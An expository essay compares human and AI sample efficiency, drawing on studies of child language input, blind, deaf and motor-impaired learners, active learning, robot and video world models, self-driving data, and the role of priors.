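The words children hear may make less sense without the sights that go with them. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained text-only models on transcripts from BabyView, a newer and larger collection of head-camera recordings. The transcripts they used came from 20 English-speaking families and totaled 2.8 million tokens, about what one child hears in a year at the low end of the usual estimates.

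Models trained on a single family's speech scored about 56% on Zorro, a grammar test that uses simple vocabulary and where guessing scores 50%. A GPT-2 model trained on all the families' speech scored 67%. But every model scored about 50% on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge, however much speech it was trained on. Scores also differed by several points between models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families.

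For comparison, Feng and colleagues trained models on up to 200 million tokens of simple conversations between children and adults, written by GPT-4. Scores on most tests rose faster with these conversations than with real ones. But the smallest synthetic set was more than three times the size of all the real conversations together, so the difference may come from the amount of text as well as its quality.

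If real speech is less useful to a model, one reason could be that speakers leave out what they and the child can both see. "Put that one back in there" is clear to a toddler looking at a box of toys, but the transcript doesn't show what "that one" and "there" refer to. Feng and colleagues suggest another reason, that life at home may not cover enough of the world, and that books and trips outside would add what is missing. They recommend that future work include what the child sees. Training the same models on the video as well would help to separate these explanations.

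The models' predictions were also a poor guide to children's vocabulary. A simple count of how often each word occurs did just as well at predicting the age at which children learn it.

### What a head camera misses

The recordings leave out most of a child's life. Vong and colleagues had footage of about one waking hour in a hundred. The SAYCam children also weren't typical, since each had a psychologist as a main caregiver. A camera doesn't record touch, taste or the effort of lifting something. It shows which way the head is facing, but not exactly what the child is looking at.

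Data on the child's own movements is missing too, and Su and colleagues suspected that their head-camera model needed it to learn physics. CVCL had even less information, because it learned from separate still frames. A single frame doesn't show whether someone is opening a door or closing it, so the lack of motion probably affects verb learning most.

In other ways the model's task was easier than the child's. The model received written words with spaces between them, while a baby hears a stream of sound and has to work out where each word begins. The model could also process the same 61 hours repeatedly.

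CVCL also benefited from the child's choices, though it made none itself. When a toddler picks up a ball and holds it close, the ball fills the picture, often just as a parent names it.

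## How do people learn without sight, hearing or movement?

CVCL learned its few words by matching speech to what a boy saw, but children born blind also learn to talk. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that billions of sensory tokens can't be what makes people smart, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else.

Xie and Alanwar cite estimates from the 1980s of 10 million bits a second for sight, a million for touch, and 100,000 each for hearing and smell. By that count, someone born blind gets about a tenth of the usual sensory data, while someone born deaf gets 99% of it. But the amount of data doesn't determine ability. Blindness is not a severe handicap to thinking, and deafness does affect thinking in children who grow up without a language they can perceive.

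### Learning to talk without seeing

Blind children tend to be slower to start building a vocabulary. In *The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson asked the parents of 40 blind children which words on a standard checklist their child said, then worked out the age at which a typical sighted child has a vocabulary of that size. The blind children were 24 months old on average and about 7 months behind, but they ranged from 11 months ahead to more than 44 months behind. About a fifth were ahead of the typical sighted child. If blindness made no difference, we would expect half to be ahead.

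The delay grew by about two weeks for each month of age, so the blind children's vocabularies were developing at roughly half the usual speed. Part of this growth in the delay may come from the method, since a one-year-old can't be eighteen months behind and the checklist is meant for children of up to 30 months. Lack of sight may not explain the whole delay. Children whose blindness came from a condition of the central nervous system were 12 months behind on average, and those with eye conditions were 4 months behind, but the groups were small and the difference could be due to chance.

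These figures give a rough idea of how many more words children need to hear if they can't see. The average blind child in the study took 24 months to build the vocabulary that a sighted child has at 17 months, or 1.4 times as long. A child learning at half the usual speed would take twice as long. Factors of 1.4 or 2 are tiny compared with the gap between the number of words people learn from and the number language models learn from, so sight would explain very little of that gap if it had a similar effect on later learning.

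The calculation assumes that blind and sighted children hear similar amounts of speech, and they seem to. In *Comparing language input in homes of young blind and sighted children*, Campbell, Righter and colleagues analysed day-long recordings of 15 blind and 15 sighted children. Software counted 2,124 adult words an hour around the blind children and 2,117 around the sighted children. Highly visual words such as "see" and "moon" made up about a tenth of the words in both groups. The one clear difference was that blind children heard slightly more about past, future and imagined events. The sample was too small to rule out moderate differences, but there was no sign that parents described more to make up for what their children couldn't see.

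Blind children also miss many of the moments in which a toddler picks something up and a parent names it. In the first months of life, sighted babies reach for things they see, but blind babies are 8 to 12 months old when they start reaching for things they hear. A parent can't follow a blind child's gaze to tell what the child is attending to, and the child can't see where the parent is pointing.

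Landau and Gleitman (1984) found a milder delay in an older study, *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child*. They followed three blind children from 18 months to five years and reported that their speech developed normally after a slow start. The children used "look" and "see" by about 30 months, as early as sighted children do.

Landau and Gleitman asked a blind three-year-old to touch or look at various objects to find out what "touch" and "look" meant to her. When they told her to touch a table, she tapped or banged it. When they told her to look at it, she ran her hands all over it. Sighted children in blindfolds who were told to look at the table turned their covered eyes towards it. The blind girl also knew that other people see differently. She turned round when asked to let her mother see the back of her trousers, and hid an object behind her body when asked to make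 sure her mother couldn't see it. According to Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Landau and Gleitman's 1985 book describes a blind four-year-old, Kelly, who knew that sighted people could perceive colours and she couldn't.

The girl could hardly have learned "look" just from what was happening when she heard it. In 15 hours of video, her mother used almost every common verb, including "look", "play" and "put", when an object was in or near the child's hand. The sentences gave better clues, since her mother said "Let's see if Granny's home" but never "Let's put if Granny's home". Landau and Gleitman argued that children combine such clues with the situation to work out what verbs mean. Language models learn from the same kind of pattern, but a three-year-old has learned from perhaps 6 to 20 million words.

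These children also had difficulties. They often didn't know what was going on around them or what a conversation was about, and until about the age of three they could behave so oddly that people called them autistic. Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, matched 36 blind children with sighted children who had equally large vocabularies, and found that the blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see".

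### What blind adults know about appearance

By adulthood, blind people know the meanings of visual words very well. Bedny and colleagues asked 25 people who were blind from birth and 22 sighted people to rate how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. The verbs included nearly all the common English ones for seeing and giving off light, and on these the two groups' judgements were indistinguishable. Blind people distinguished a brief peek from a long stare, and a blaze from a weaker glow. Ten of the 25 blind participants had a postgraduate degree. People who volunteer to spend six to eight hours rating verbs aren't typical, but these ten show that someone can reach a high level of education without ever having seen.

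Blind people know less about what particular things look like. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted adults to sort 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The correlation between the two groups was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer the wings and feathers, but not the red breast. If blind people learned mainly from descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people found it the easiest of the three to describe. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* also points out that both groups knew that elephants are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged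 bears to be larger than cows.

*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a later study by Kim and colleagues, which found a similar mixture of missing facts and real understanding. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow. But blind participants, like sighted ones, expected two natural objects of the same kind to share a colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They reasoned the same way about invented objects from an imaginary island. Bedny, the study's senior author, concluded in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that conversation is better at teaching people how colour works than at teaching them arbitrary facts about colours.

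This partly supports LeCun's view that language leaves out what everyone knows, since people seldom need to tell each other that bananas are yellow. It also supports Fridman's reply that a learner can work out much about the world from words. The blind participants had learned how colour works almost entirely through language, using only as much of it as a person encounters in a lifetime.

*Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* (Sak-Wernicka, 2015) found that blind adults sometimes understood the intentions and feelings of people in a conversation differently than sighted adults did. Sak-Wernicka attributed the difference to missing information, because the blind adults could reason about other people's minds just as well.

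### Deaf children need a language they can perceive

Deafness removes only about 1% of sensory data, but that includes speech. Most deaf children have hearing parents, who usually don't know a sign language when the child is born. Children tend to get hearing aids or cochlear implants months later, and these don't fully restore hearing. Unless someone signs to them, deaf children may get almost no language in their first years, even though they can see, touch and move as well as other children.

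Patel cites deaf people as another example of how little data people need, arguing that those who only sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. But sign languages are complete languages. American Sign Language (ASL), for example, has its own grammar and a full vocabulary, and children who see it from birth learn it about as readily as hearing children learn speech. In 1972, Ursula Bellugi and Susan Fischer found that people fluent in both ASL and English produced about half as many signs a second as words, but conveyed ideas at about the same rate. A signer can therefore take in fewer tokens without getting less language. The deaf people who do get much less language than hearing people are the most likely to have difficulties.

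Children fall behind when they start learning language late. In the 2025 study of early words, Campbell and colleagues also compared 20 deaf toddlers who had implants with hearing children with equally large vocabularies, about 265 words on average. The deaf children were 35 months old and the hearing children 24 months, but the deaf children had had access to speech for only 21 months, so they had learned about as many words per month of access as the hearing children. This comparison is rough, because the researchers chose the hearing children for the size of their vocabularies. Still, it suggests that the deaf children were behind because they had missed months of language, not because they learned slowly once they had it.

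Even with an implant, the amount of speech around a child may not be a good measure of how much of it the child hears. Cychosz, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *The everyday speech environments of preschoolers with and without cochlear implants*, found that 18 children with implants were exposed to about as much speech as hearing children, but their home environments predicted their speech development less well.

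Deaf children without a language often invent gestures, called homesign, to communicate with their families. *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology* describes four American children, aged three and four, who had never been exposed to sign language and spoke at most an occasional word. According to the paper, such children can create the beginnings of a phonology, the system by which a language builds words from a small set of parts. They had only their hearing parents' gestures to learn from, so they must have contributed much of this system themselves.

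Homesign is still much more limited than a full language. In Nicaragua, deaf children brought their homesigns to a newly expanded school, and within two cohorts the pupils had turned these into a language with a complex structure. Xie and Alanwar cite research on adults who had learned only an early form of this language as children. These adults had watched other people all their lives, but they did worse on false-belief tasks, which test whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken, for instance about where an object is. They may have missed schooling and conversation as well as vocabulary, and it is hard to tell which mattered most.

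Speech carries only about 39 bits a second, or four millionths of the estimate for sight. But a child without language can be worse off than a child without sight, so the number of bits is a poor guide to what a child needs.

### Children who can hardly move

In 2002, von Gontard and colleagues gave intelligence tests to children and teenagers with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles. Many children with the disease never walk, but those tested scored about as well as their healthy siblings and other healthy children. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that babies form their first ideas about objects by acting on them. If so, a child who can hardly move should have trouble learning to think. Spinal muscular atrophy is a good test of this because it largely spares the parts of the brain involved in thinking.

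People don't need to practise speaking to understand speech. In 1962, the linguist Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who had been unable to speak from birth because of a motor disorder, but had learned to understand English.

These cases show that children can learn without walking or talking, but not that they can learn without acting at all. Most children with spinal muscular atrophy can move their eyes and have some use of their hands. They can look at a toy or ask for it and someone will bring it to them, so they affect what happens next even when another person does most of the moving.

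### What the remaining senses provide

Someone who thinks sensory data matters can reply that none of these people learned from words alone. A blind child learns what a cup is by holding it, drinking from it and hearing it hit the floor. Even the bananas and books whose colour blind people reason about are things they have held. The blind children Campbell and colleagues recorded also had about as much back-and-forth with adults as the sighted children did. Touch, hearing, movement and interaction with other people may together ground a child's words well enough without sight.

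People who are both deaf and blind are a harder case for this reply. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned English from words her teacher spelled into her hand, and graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. So a person can learn a whole language through touch, though Keller had already seen and heard for 19 months and then had a devoted teacher for decades. People who are deafblind from birth vary much more in how they develop. Many causes of deafblindness also affect the brain, and a child may get very little language without a skilled partner, so it is hard to tell how much of any difficulty comes from the missing senses.

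Touch also supplies a lot of data. At a million bits a second, a twelve-year-old would have received 25 terabytes through touch, slightly more than the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. The rate is an old and very rough estimate, but it means even a deafblind child may take in as many bits as a language model does.

The cases of sensory loss therefore show that how much sensory data people receive doesn't explain their abilities. One of Bedny's participants had earned a doctorate with about a tenth of the usual amount of sensory data. A learner may still need some contact with things it can affect and people who respond to it. Everyone in these studies had both kinds of contact, which a language model lacks during pretraining.

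## Does acting in the world teach more than watching it?

A language model's pretraining text doesn't change in response to what the model has learned or got wrong. A baby curious about falling spoons, however, can drop one and then drop it again. Acting might therefore make each example more useful, which would help explain how children learn from so little. Experiments suggest that a model needs surprisingly little action data once it has been trained on a lot of video, but models that act still need far more practice than people do.

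### What an action can add

An agent that acts can choose its own examples, which researchers call active learning. Suppose a toy has a dial with 1,024 settings and plays a tune at some unknown setting and every setting above it. A child who can turn the dial starts in the middle, listens, and rules out half the settings. Each further try halves what is left, so ten tries are enough to find the lowest setting that works. A child who only watches the dial jump to random settings has to wait until it has landed on both the lowest setting that works and the one just below it, which takes about 1,500 jumps on average. The child who chooses needs about 150 times fewer examples, even though both reason equally well.

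Acting can also show what causes what. Suppose another toy has a lever and a light. Half the time the lever is down and the light is on, and the rest of the time the lever is up and the light is off. The lever might switch on the light, or a hidden motor might both move the lever and switch on the light. Under either explanation, each pattern has a probability of one half, so any series of *n* independent observations has a probability of (1/2)ⁿ. Watching for longer therefore doesn't help the child tell which explanation is right.

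Now the child pushes the lever down while the light is off. The light will come on if the lever controls it and stay off if the motor does, so one push is enough to tell which. Even if the toy is faulty and gives the wrong result one time in ten, each push followed by the light coming on multiplies the odds in favour of the lever by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so two such pushes multiply them by 81.

A learner can also find out what a lever does by watching somebody else push it. Text contains many reports of what happened when people tried things, and a language model can learn about causes from them. But during pretraining, the model can't run the test that would resolve its own uncertainty.

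A learner that acts also gets examples of its own mistakes and of how to recover from them. Good drivers rarely drift towards the verge, so a program that learns to drive by imitating recordings of them has hardly any examples of how to steer back. Suppose the program makes a mistake in one decision out of a thousand, and a trip takes 100 decisions. It makes 0.1 bad decisions per trip on average if it always recovers at once, but about 5 if it never recovers, because each mistake then spoils the rest of the trip, which is 50 decisions on average.

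These benefits come from better examples, so counting the bytes that reach a child wouldn't measure them. A child who picks the right experiment learns more from each example, but only because the child can act, which makes the rival explanations of the gap harder to separate.

### Kittens and babies

The two children in the dial example see different things. To find out whether movement itself matters, researchers have to show an active and a passive learner the same scene. The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein did this in 1963 with kittens that had grown up in the dark. For three hours a day, they put pairs of kittens in a lit carousel. One kitten walked, and a linkage carried the other along so that it saw much the same things.

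Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had only ridden showed no sign of doing so. In a later experiment, Hein and colleagues let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. The kittens passed the test with the eye they had used for walking and failed with the other, so timidity caused by the ride can't alone explain the failures.

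Other researchers had trouble repeating the carousel result. In 1988, Walk and colleagues tested whether the passive kittens had just been bored. Some kittens couldn't walk around but could watch toy cars race on a track, and they learned to judge depth. Kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing interesting to watch did not. Attention may therefore matter more than walking. The experiments also tested how well kittens use sight to guide their movements, the skill most likely to need practice in moving. They provide little evidence about whether a child must move to learn what a cup is. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, who can hardly move, score as well on intelligence tests as their siblings.

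Those children can still choose where to look. Babies do this from the start, according to an MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences account of research by the psychologists Laura Schulz and Rebecca Saxe. In one study, 144 babies saw the same animated animals repeatedly, with an occasional new one. They looked longer at the new animals and soon turned away from the familiar ones, much as a mathematical model of rational exploration predicted. A learner like this wastes little time on what it already knows. In ordinary pretraining, a language model uses as much computation on a sentence it could have predicted as on one it couldn't.

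Older children set themselves problems. Schulz points out that toddlers will put clothes pegs on a cat without being told to. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has long compared young children to scientists because they form ideas about causes and test them through play.

Caroline Rowland and colleagues apply a similar idea to language, proposing that children learn faster than AI because of how they learn, not how much information they receive (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, *Brains over Bots*, 2025). When a baby crawls towards an exciting toy or points at it, she creates a new opportunity to learn. The theory is plausible, but it draws together existing research, so we can't use it to estimate how many fewer words a child needs to hear because she crawls and points.

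A learner that only watches can also get some of the benefit of acting. For example, the model CVCL learned nouns from head-camera video, and the choices of the toddler wearing the camera determined what the video showed. If watching someone else act teaches nearly as much as acting, a model might learn most of what it needs from video and need only a little data about its own actions.

### How much action data does a video model need?

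One test used V-JEPA 2, the Meta model that did little better than guessing on IntPhys 2. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) first trained it to predict hidden parts of more than a million hours of video. They then stopped adjusting the encoder and trained a new predictor on just under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people operated by remote control.

Seven numbers describe the robot's gripper at each moment: three for its position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. The new predictor takes the frames so far, the state of the gripper and an action, and predicts the representation of the next frame. The recordings included both successes and failures, with no labels to distinguish them.

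To make the robot do something, the researchers gave the model a picture of the goal. The program then looked for the action that minimised

distance to goal = | predicted representation after the action − representation of the goal picture |

The program evaluated 800 random actions, kept the best, and drew new ones similar to those, repeating the process for ten rounds. The robot carried out the resulting action, the camera took another picture, and the program planned again. Planning each action took 16 seconds.

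Assran and colleagues tried this in two laboratories that hadn't contributed to the robot recordings. The table compares the results with those of Octo, a model that imitates recorded demonstrations. V-JEPA 2's predictor learned from 23,000 robot recordings. Octo learned from over a million, and the researchers then trained it further on the collection that the 62 hours came from.

| Task (20 trials each) | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
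|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a given place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

So 62 hours of action data can be enough for simple tasks in a new room. The comparison doesn't prove that the million hours of video made the difference, because Octo imitates whereas V-JEPA 2 plans. There is some reason to doubt that they did, because more video evidently doesn't guarantee a better planner. Cosmos, a video-generating model, had trained on 20 million hours, but when the researchers used it to plan in much the same way, it never managed to pick up an object and put it elsewhere. It was also so slow, at four minutes per action, that it could consider only a tenth as many actions as V-JEPA 2 in each round.

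The robot also had help from people. For the last two tasks in the table, they supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, such as the gripper holding the cup. The researchers also moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. A toddler can put a cup on a table without either kind of help.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, measured more directly how much action data a model needs. Their world model, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of video of people playing the video game Minecraft. They trained several versions on all the video but gave each a different amount of the players' mouse and keyboard actions, then tested how well each version predicted what the screen would show after a series of actions.

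The results are scaled so that a model with no action data scores 0% and one with all of it scores 100%. With actions for 10 hours, the model scored 53% on a pixel-by-pixel measure and 75% on a measure of visual structure. With actions for 100 hours, or 4% of the total, it scored 85% and 100%.

The model could also apply what it had learned about actions to new surroundings, as long as it had trained on video of them. In another experiment, it had action data only for Minecraft's ordinary landscapes, and video without action data for two strange regions, one of them an underworld full of lava. It achieved 76% and 80% on the two measures in those regions. When Hafner and colleagues also left out the video of those regions, its predictions for the underworld were poor.

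This probably works because the video already shows the results of actions. When a player breaks a block, the video shows it breaking, and the model only has to learn which button goes with that event. Web video of people cooking or fixing bicycles has the same advantage, though a robot's hands differ from a cook's and the video doesn't record how hard anyone pushed.

Predicting the screen is easier than playing well. To train an agent to play, Hafner and colleagues used the recorded actions from all 2,541 hours of play. The agent first imitated the players and then practised inside its own world model, where it could learn from its mistakes without playing the real game. This practice helped most with the hardest steps. The trained agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games and found a diamond in 0.7%. Finding a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and people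 who know the game do it in 20 minutes on average.

Dreamer 4 is a large improvement on an earlier OpenAI agent, which rarely got beyond making sticks despite having about 100 times as much data. But Dreamer 4's 2,541 hours of data still amount to more than a year of full-time work, and a person who had played that long would expect to find a diamond in nearly every game. Learning from its own imagined mistakes didn't bring Dreamer 4 close to human sample efficiency.

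If a model needs so little action data, a lack of it can't explain much of the gap between people and AI. It is still unclear how much choosing one's own examples helps, because both models learned from recordings that people chose to make.

### The shortage of robot data

Robots need more than accurate predictions, and records of robots at work are scarce. Most robot makers now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models typically need demonstrations and further training for each task, and often do badly when conditions change (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, 2026). The high cost of collecting data is holding back the use of robots, according to The Robot Report's *AGIBOT introduces Genie Sim 3.0 simulation platform for embodied AI* (2026).

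One way to collect demonstrations is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while it records what it senses and does. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel points out that a person can learn to operate almost any robot this way within hours. Yet robots still can't do complex, open-ended work, even though companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations. One million hours is more than the total time sixty children have spent awake by age four.

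The operator has used hands for decades. The robot's million hours of data also record what somebody else decided to do, often the same few tasks in the same few places, so they are much less varied than a toddler's experience. Still, the robot needs so much more data than the operator that poor learning seems to explain part of the gap.

Practising in simulation is cheaper than practising on real robots, because a simulated robot can drop plates without breaking anything and many copies can practise at once. However, simulated friction and contact never quite match real friction and contact. GamesBeat's *Agibot unveils Genie Sim 3.0 open-source robot simulation platform* reports that AgiBot, a Chinese robot company, has released more than 10,000 hours of simulated data covering over 200 tasks. A four-year-old has been awake for well under twice that long. NVIDIA trained its GR00T N1.6 model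 on a mixture of simulated data and demonstrations from several kinds of robot.

Another source is egocentric video, which people record from their own point of view as they work. It shows hands handling real objects and requires no robot, but engineers have to work out how a person's movements correspond to a robot's. V-JEPA 2's training video included 168 hours of it, a tiny fraction of the total.

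Models trained for robots are improving quickly. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable vision-language-action model. In tests on more than 200 tasks, it succeeded 30% to 100% more often than an earlier model, depending on the type of task. It closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, while the earlier model never did either, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

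A new employee would probably take a morning to learn to pick metal brackets out of bins and sort them in the order a production line needs. A humanoid robot running this model and a companion model did this job on Mercedes-Benz lines in Hungary and Germany with 96% success. Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts this covered or how fast the robot worked, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out.

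### Learning to drive

Patel estimated that self-driving programmes have used a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as a teenager learning to drive, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of earlier experience. Sixteen years at sixteen waking hours a day come to about 93,000 hours. A thousand times as much is 93 million hours of driving, or 2.8 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, and ten thousand times as much is 28 billion miles. The lower figure is consistent with the billions of miles usually cited, though a company doesn't necessarily train on every mile its cars record. The size of the gap depends mostly on how much of the teenager's life we count as practice for driving. If we counted only the 20 hours of lessons, the ratio would be nearly 5,000 times higher, in the millions.

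The two learners also reach different levels of skill. A teenager with 20 hours of practice still drives poorly, and no company would deploy a self-driving system with that level of skill in thousands of unsupervised cars.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agrees that it's unfair to compare the lessons alone with the companies' data. As a fairer comparison, he proposes letting a general learning program spend the equivalent of eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then giving it 30 hours in a real car. He argues that no existing program could learn to drive this way, because this approach would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did, and somebody would have done it already. He concludes that the brain can do things that no present algorithm can, even with the same data.

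A critic replied that the obstacle may be the size of the computer, since a model big enough to learn this way might need over a thousand times as much memory as a Tesla has on board. The critic gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of a program that now learns Atari games could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of driving day and night is about 17,500 hours, less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life, so the gap in driving would disappear if the critic is right.

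But the critic also conceded that a few ideas are missing, especially for learning a world model that carries over to new tasks. Byrnes's argument from what companies haven't done is indirect too, since they want a car they can sell soon and have little reason to train a program for eighteen simulated years. The two mainly disagree about whether a bigger model would be enough, and we can't tell from the driving record who is right.

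### Language models that control robots

Language models also learn by acting, though only after pretraining. They may need hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, so acting alone doesn't make a learner sample-efficient.

After training, a model can learn from its actions much faster, within a single session. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra works out the behavior of unfamiliar games, keeps notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact algebra of its own, and builds tools to help. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes an OpenAI employee who gave Astra a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth version of Astra's painting was remarkably good.

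Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a more systematic test, in which general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and can keep only the notes and code it has written, before being tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 have greatly sped up progress across robot-control benchmarks. By November, language models held the top two places in Playground's ranking of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed for robots.

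This counts against the claim that an AI needs huge amounts of embodied data before it can do anything useful in the physical world. But Astra does have some sensory data to draw on, since GPT-6 models train on images and video as well as text. It may also have help with controlling movement. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while the language models they tested could issue at most 0.4. Something faster therefore has to keep the robot upright, either code the model writes or a previously trained controller.

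When Berman and colleagues had models from early 2026 control the same type of humanoid without a trained controller, none got it to stand up even once. With a robot arm, the best model completed 5.5% of tasks when it directed each movement itself. Models did much better when they supervised a controller trained on robot data, though the controller usually did better still without supervision. Language models that rely on such controllers are using embodied data that another program learned from.

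Robot control has improved since then. Playground reports that, on five long-running benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November. It had risen by only 8 points in the previous year. However, robots were still slow, and most tasks with real robots remained unsolved.

We can learn something about what embodied data provides from the tasks that language models still struggle with. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on a simulated competition in which four of these models competed. They beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. Feedback on their own movements also helped. When the organisers stopped reporting how far each movement had missed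 its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the number of decisions per task more than doubled.

In one task, the robot had to lift a cooking pot with both arms. The model recognised the pot but failed because its grip was so awkward. When the organisers added a short written hint to hold the pot by its handles, the robot lifted it steadily. The hint put into words what looks like the kind of everyday physical knowledge that LeCun says people never write down.

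## Do evolution and earlier learning explain the human advantage?

A ten-year-old doesn't need to be told to lift a pot by its handles, having already lifted many other things. Whatever a learner brings to a task before seeing any of the task's data is called a "prior". People get part of their prior from evolution and the rest from experience, whereas a network usually starts from random numbers. If priors explain the human advantage, the brain's way of learning may be no better than a model's.

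### How a prior saves examples

Suppose Anna and Ben each draw marbles from a bag, putting each one back, and want to be 99% sure of the next marble's colour. Every marble is red or blue. Anna knows nothing about bags, so she treats every proportion of red as equally likely. After *n* red marbles in a row, Bayes' rule gives her a probability of

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

that the next one is red. She needs 98 red marbles in a row to reach 99%.

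Ben has opened many such bags and found that 99% of them hold a single colour, red as often as blue, and that the rest could hold any mixture. One red marble is enough for him, because it leaves a 99% chance that the whole bag is red. The probability that the next marble is red is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2/3, or 99.7%. Anna and Ben reason equally well, but Anna needs 98 times as many examples.

But Ben had to open all those earlier bags, and they count towards his lifetime total. Similarly, earlier learning can explain why a teenager needs only 20 hours of driving practice, but not why a child needs so few words over a whole childhood. That total already includes every word the child has heard since birth. Only something outside the total can explain why it is so small, such as an inheritance from evolution or what the child learns through the senses.

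### A video game without the familiar cues

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people rely on prior knowledge. The researchers built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout or rules. They recruited 120 players online for each version and told them nothing about the goal.

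| What the researchers hid | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| What each object is (plain coloured blocks) | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| What each object is (misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes) | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Where the objects are (decoy blocks everywhere) | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Which surfaces are solid or climbable | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
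| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| All these kinds of cue at once | about 20 minutes | about 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both looked like plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. With all the cues hidden, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level.

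Dubey and colleagues tested a learning program without these priors on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces were solid made no significant difference to the program. Making similar things look different nearly doubled the time it took. The researchers think this was because it used a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole picture and so tends to treat similar-looking things alike. A network's design can therefore contain a prior even if the network starts from random numbers.

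Priors don't seem to explain the whole difference in speed. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal pictures and 6,500 with the meanings hidden, while the program needed about 4 million either way. Hiding the meanings therefore cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. In the larger game, hiding everything slowed people elevenfold. If it did the same in the smaller game, people would still be about 120 times as fast as the program. That estimate favours people, because many players of the hardest version gave up before finishing.

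The remaining factor of 120 may also come from prior knowledge rather than better learning, since the players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves you left and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also changed the direction of gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

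The experiment also can't show which priors people inherit. Players must have learned that keys open doors. But their performance suffered most when they lost track of where the objects were, and babies have a basic notion of objects at two months. This is consistent with an inherited prior about objects, though babies that age have already had several hundred hours to look around.

Priors can also mislead people. In a game with a princess on the screen and rewards hidden elsewhere, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

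### What fits in a genome

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that the human genome is too small to hold a pretrained model. He is answering some people's objection that evolution was our pretraining, so it's unfair to count only one lifetime of data. He gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, but it is about 750 megabytes. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits to record because there are four kinds. The smaller figure strengthens Patel's argument because it widens the gap between the genome and the largest models, whose weights take up terabytes.

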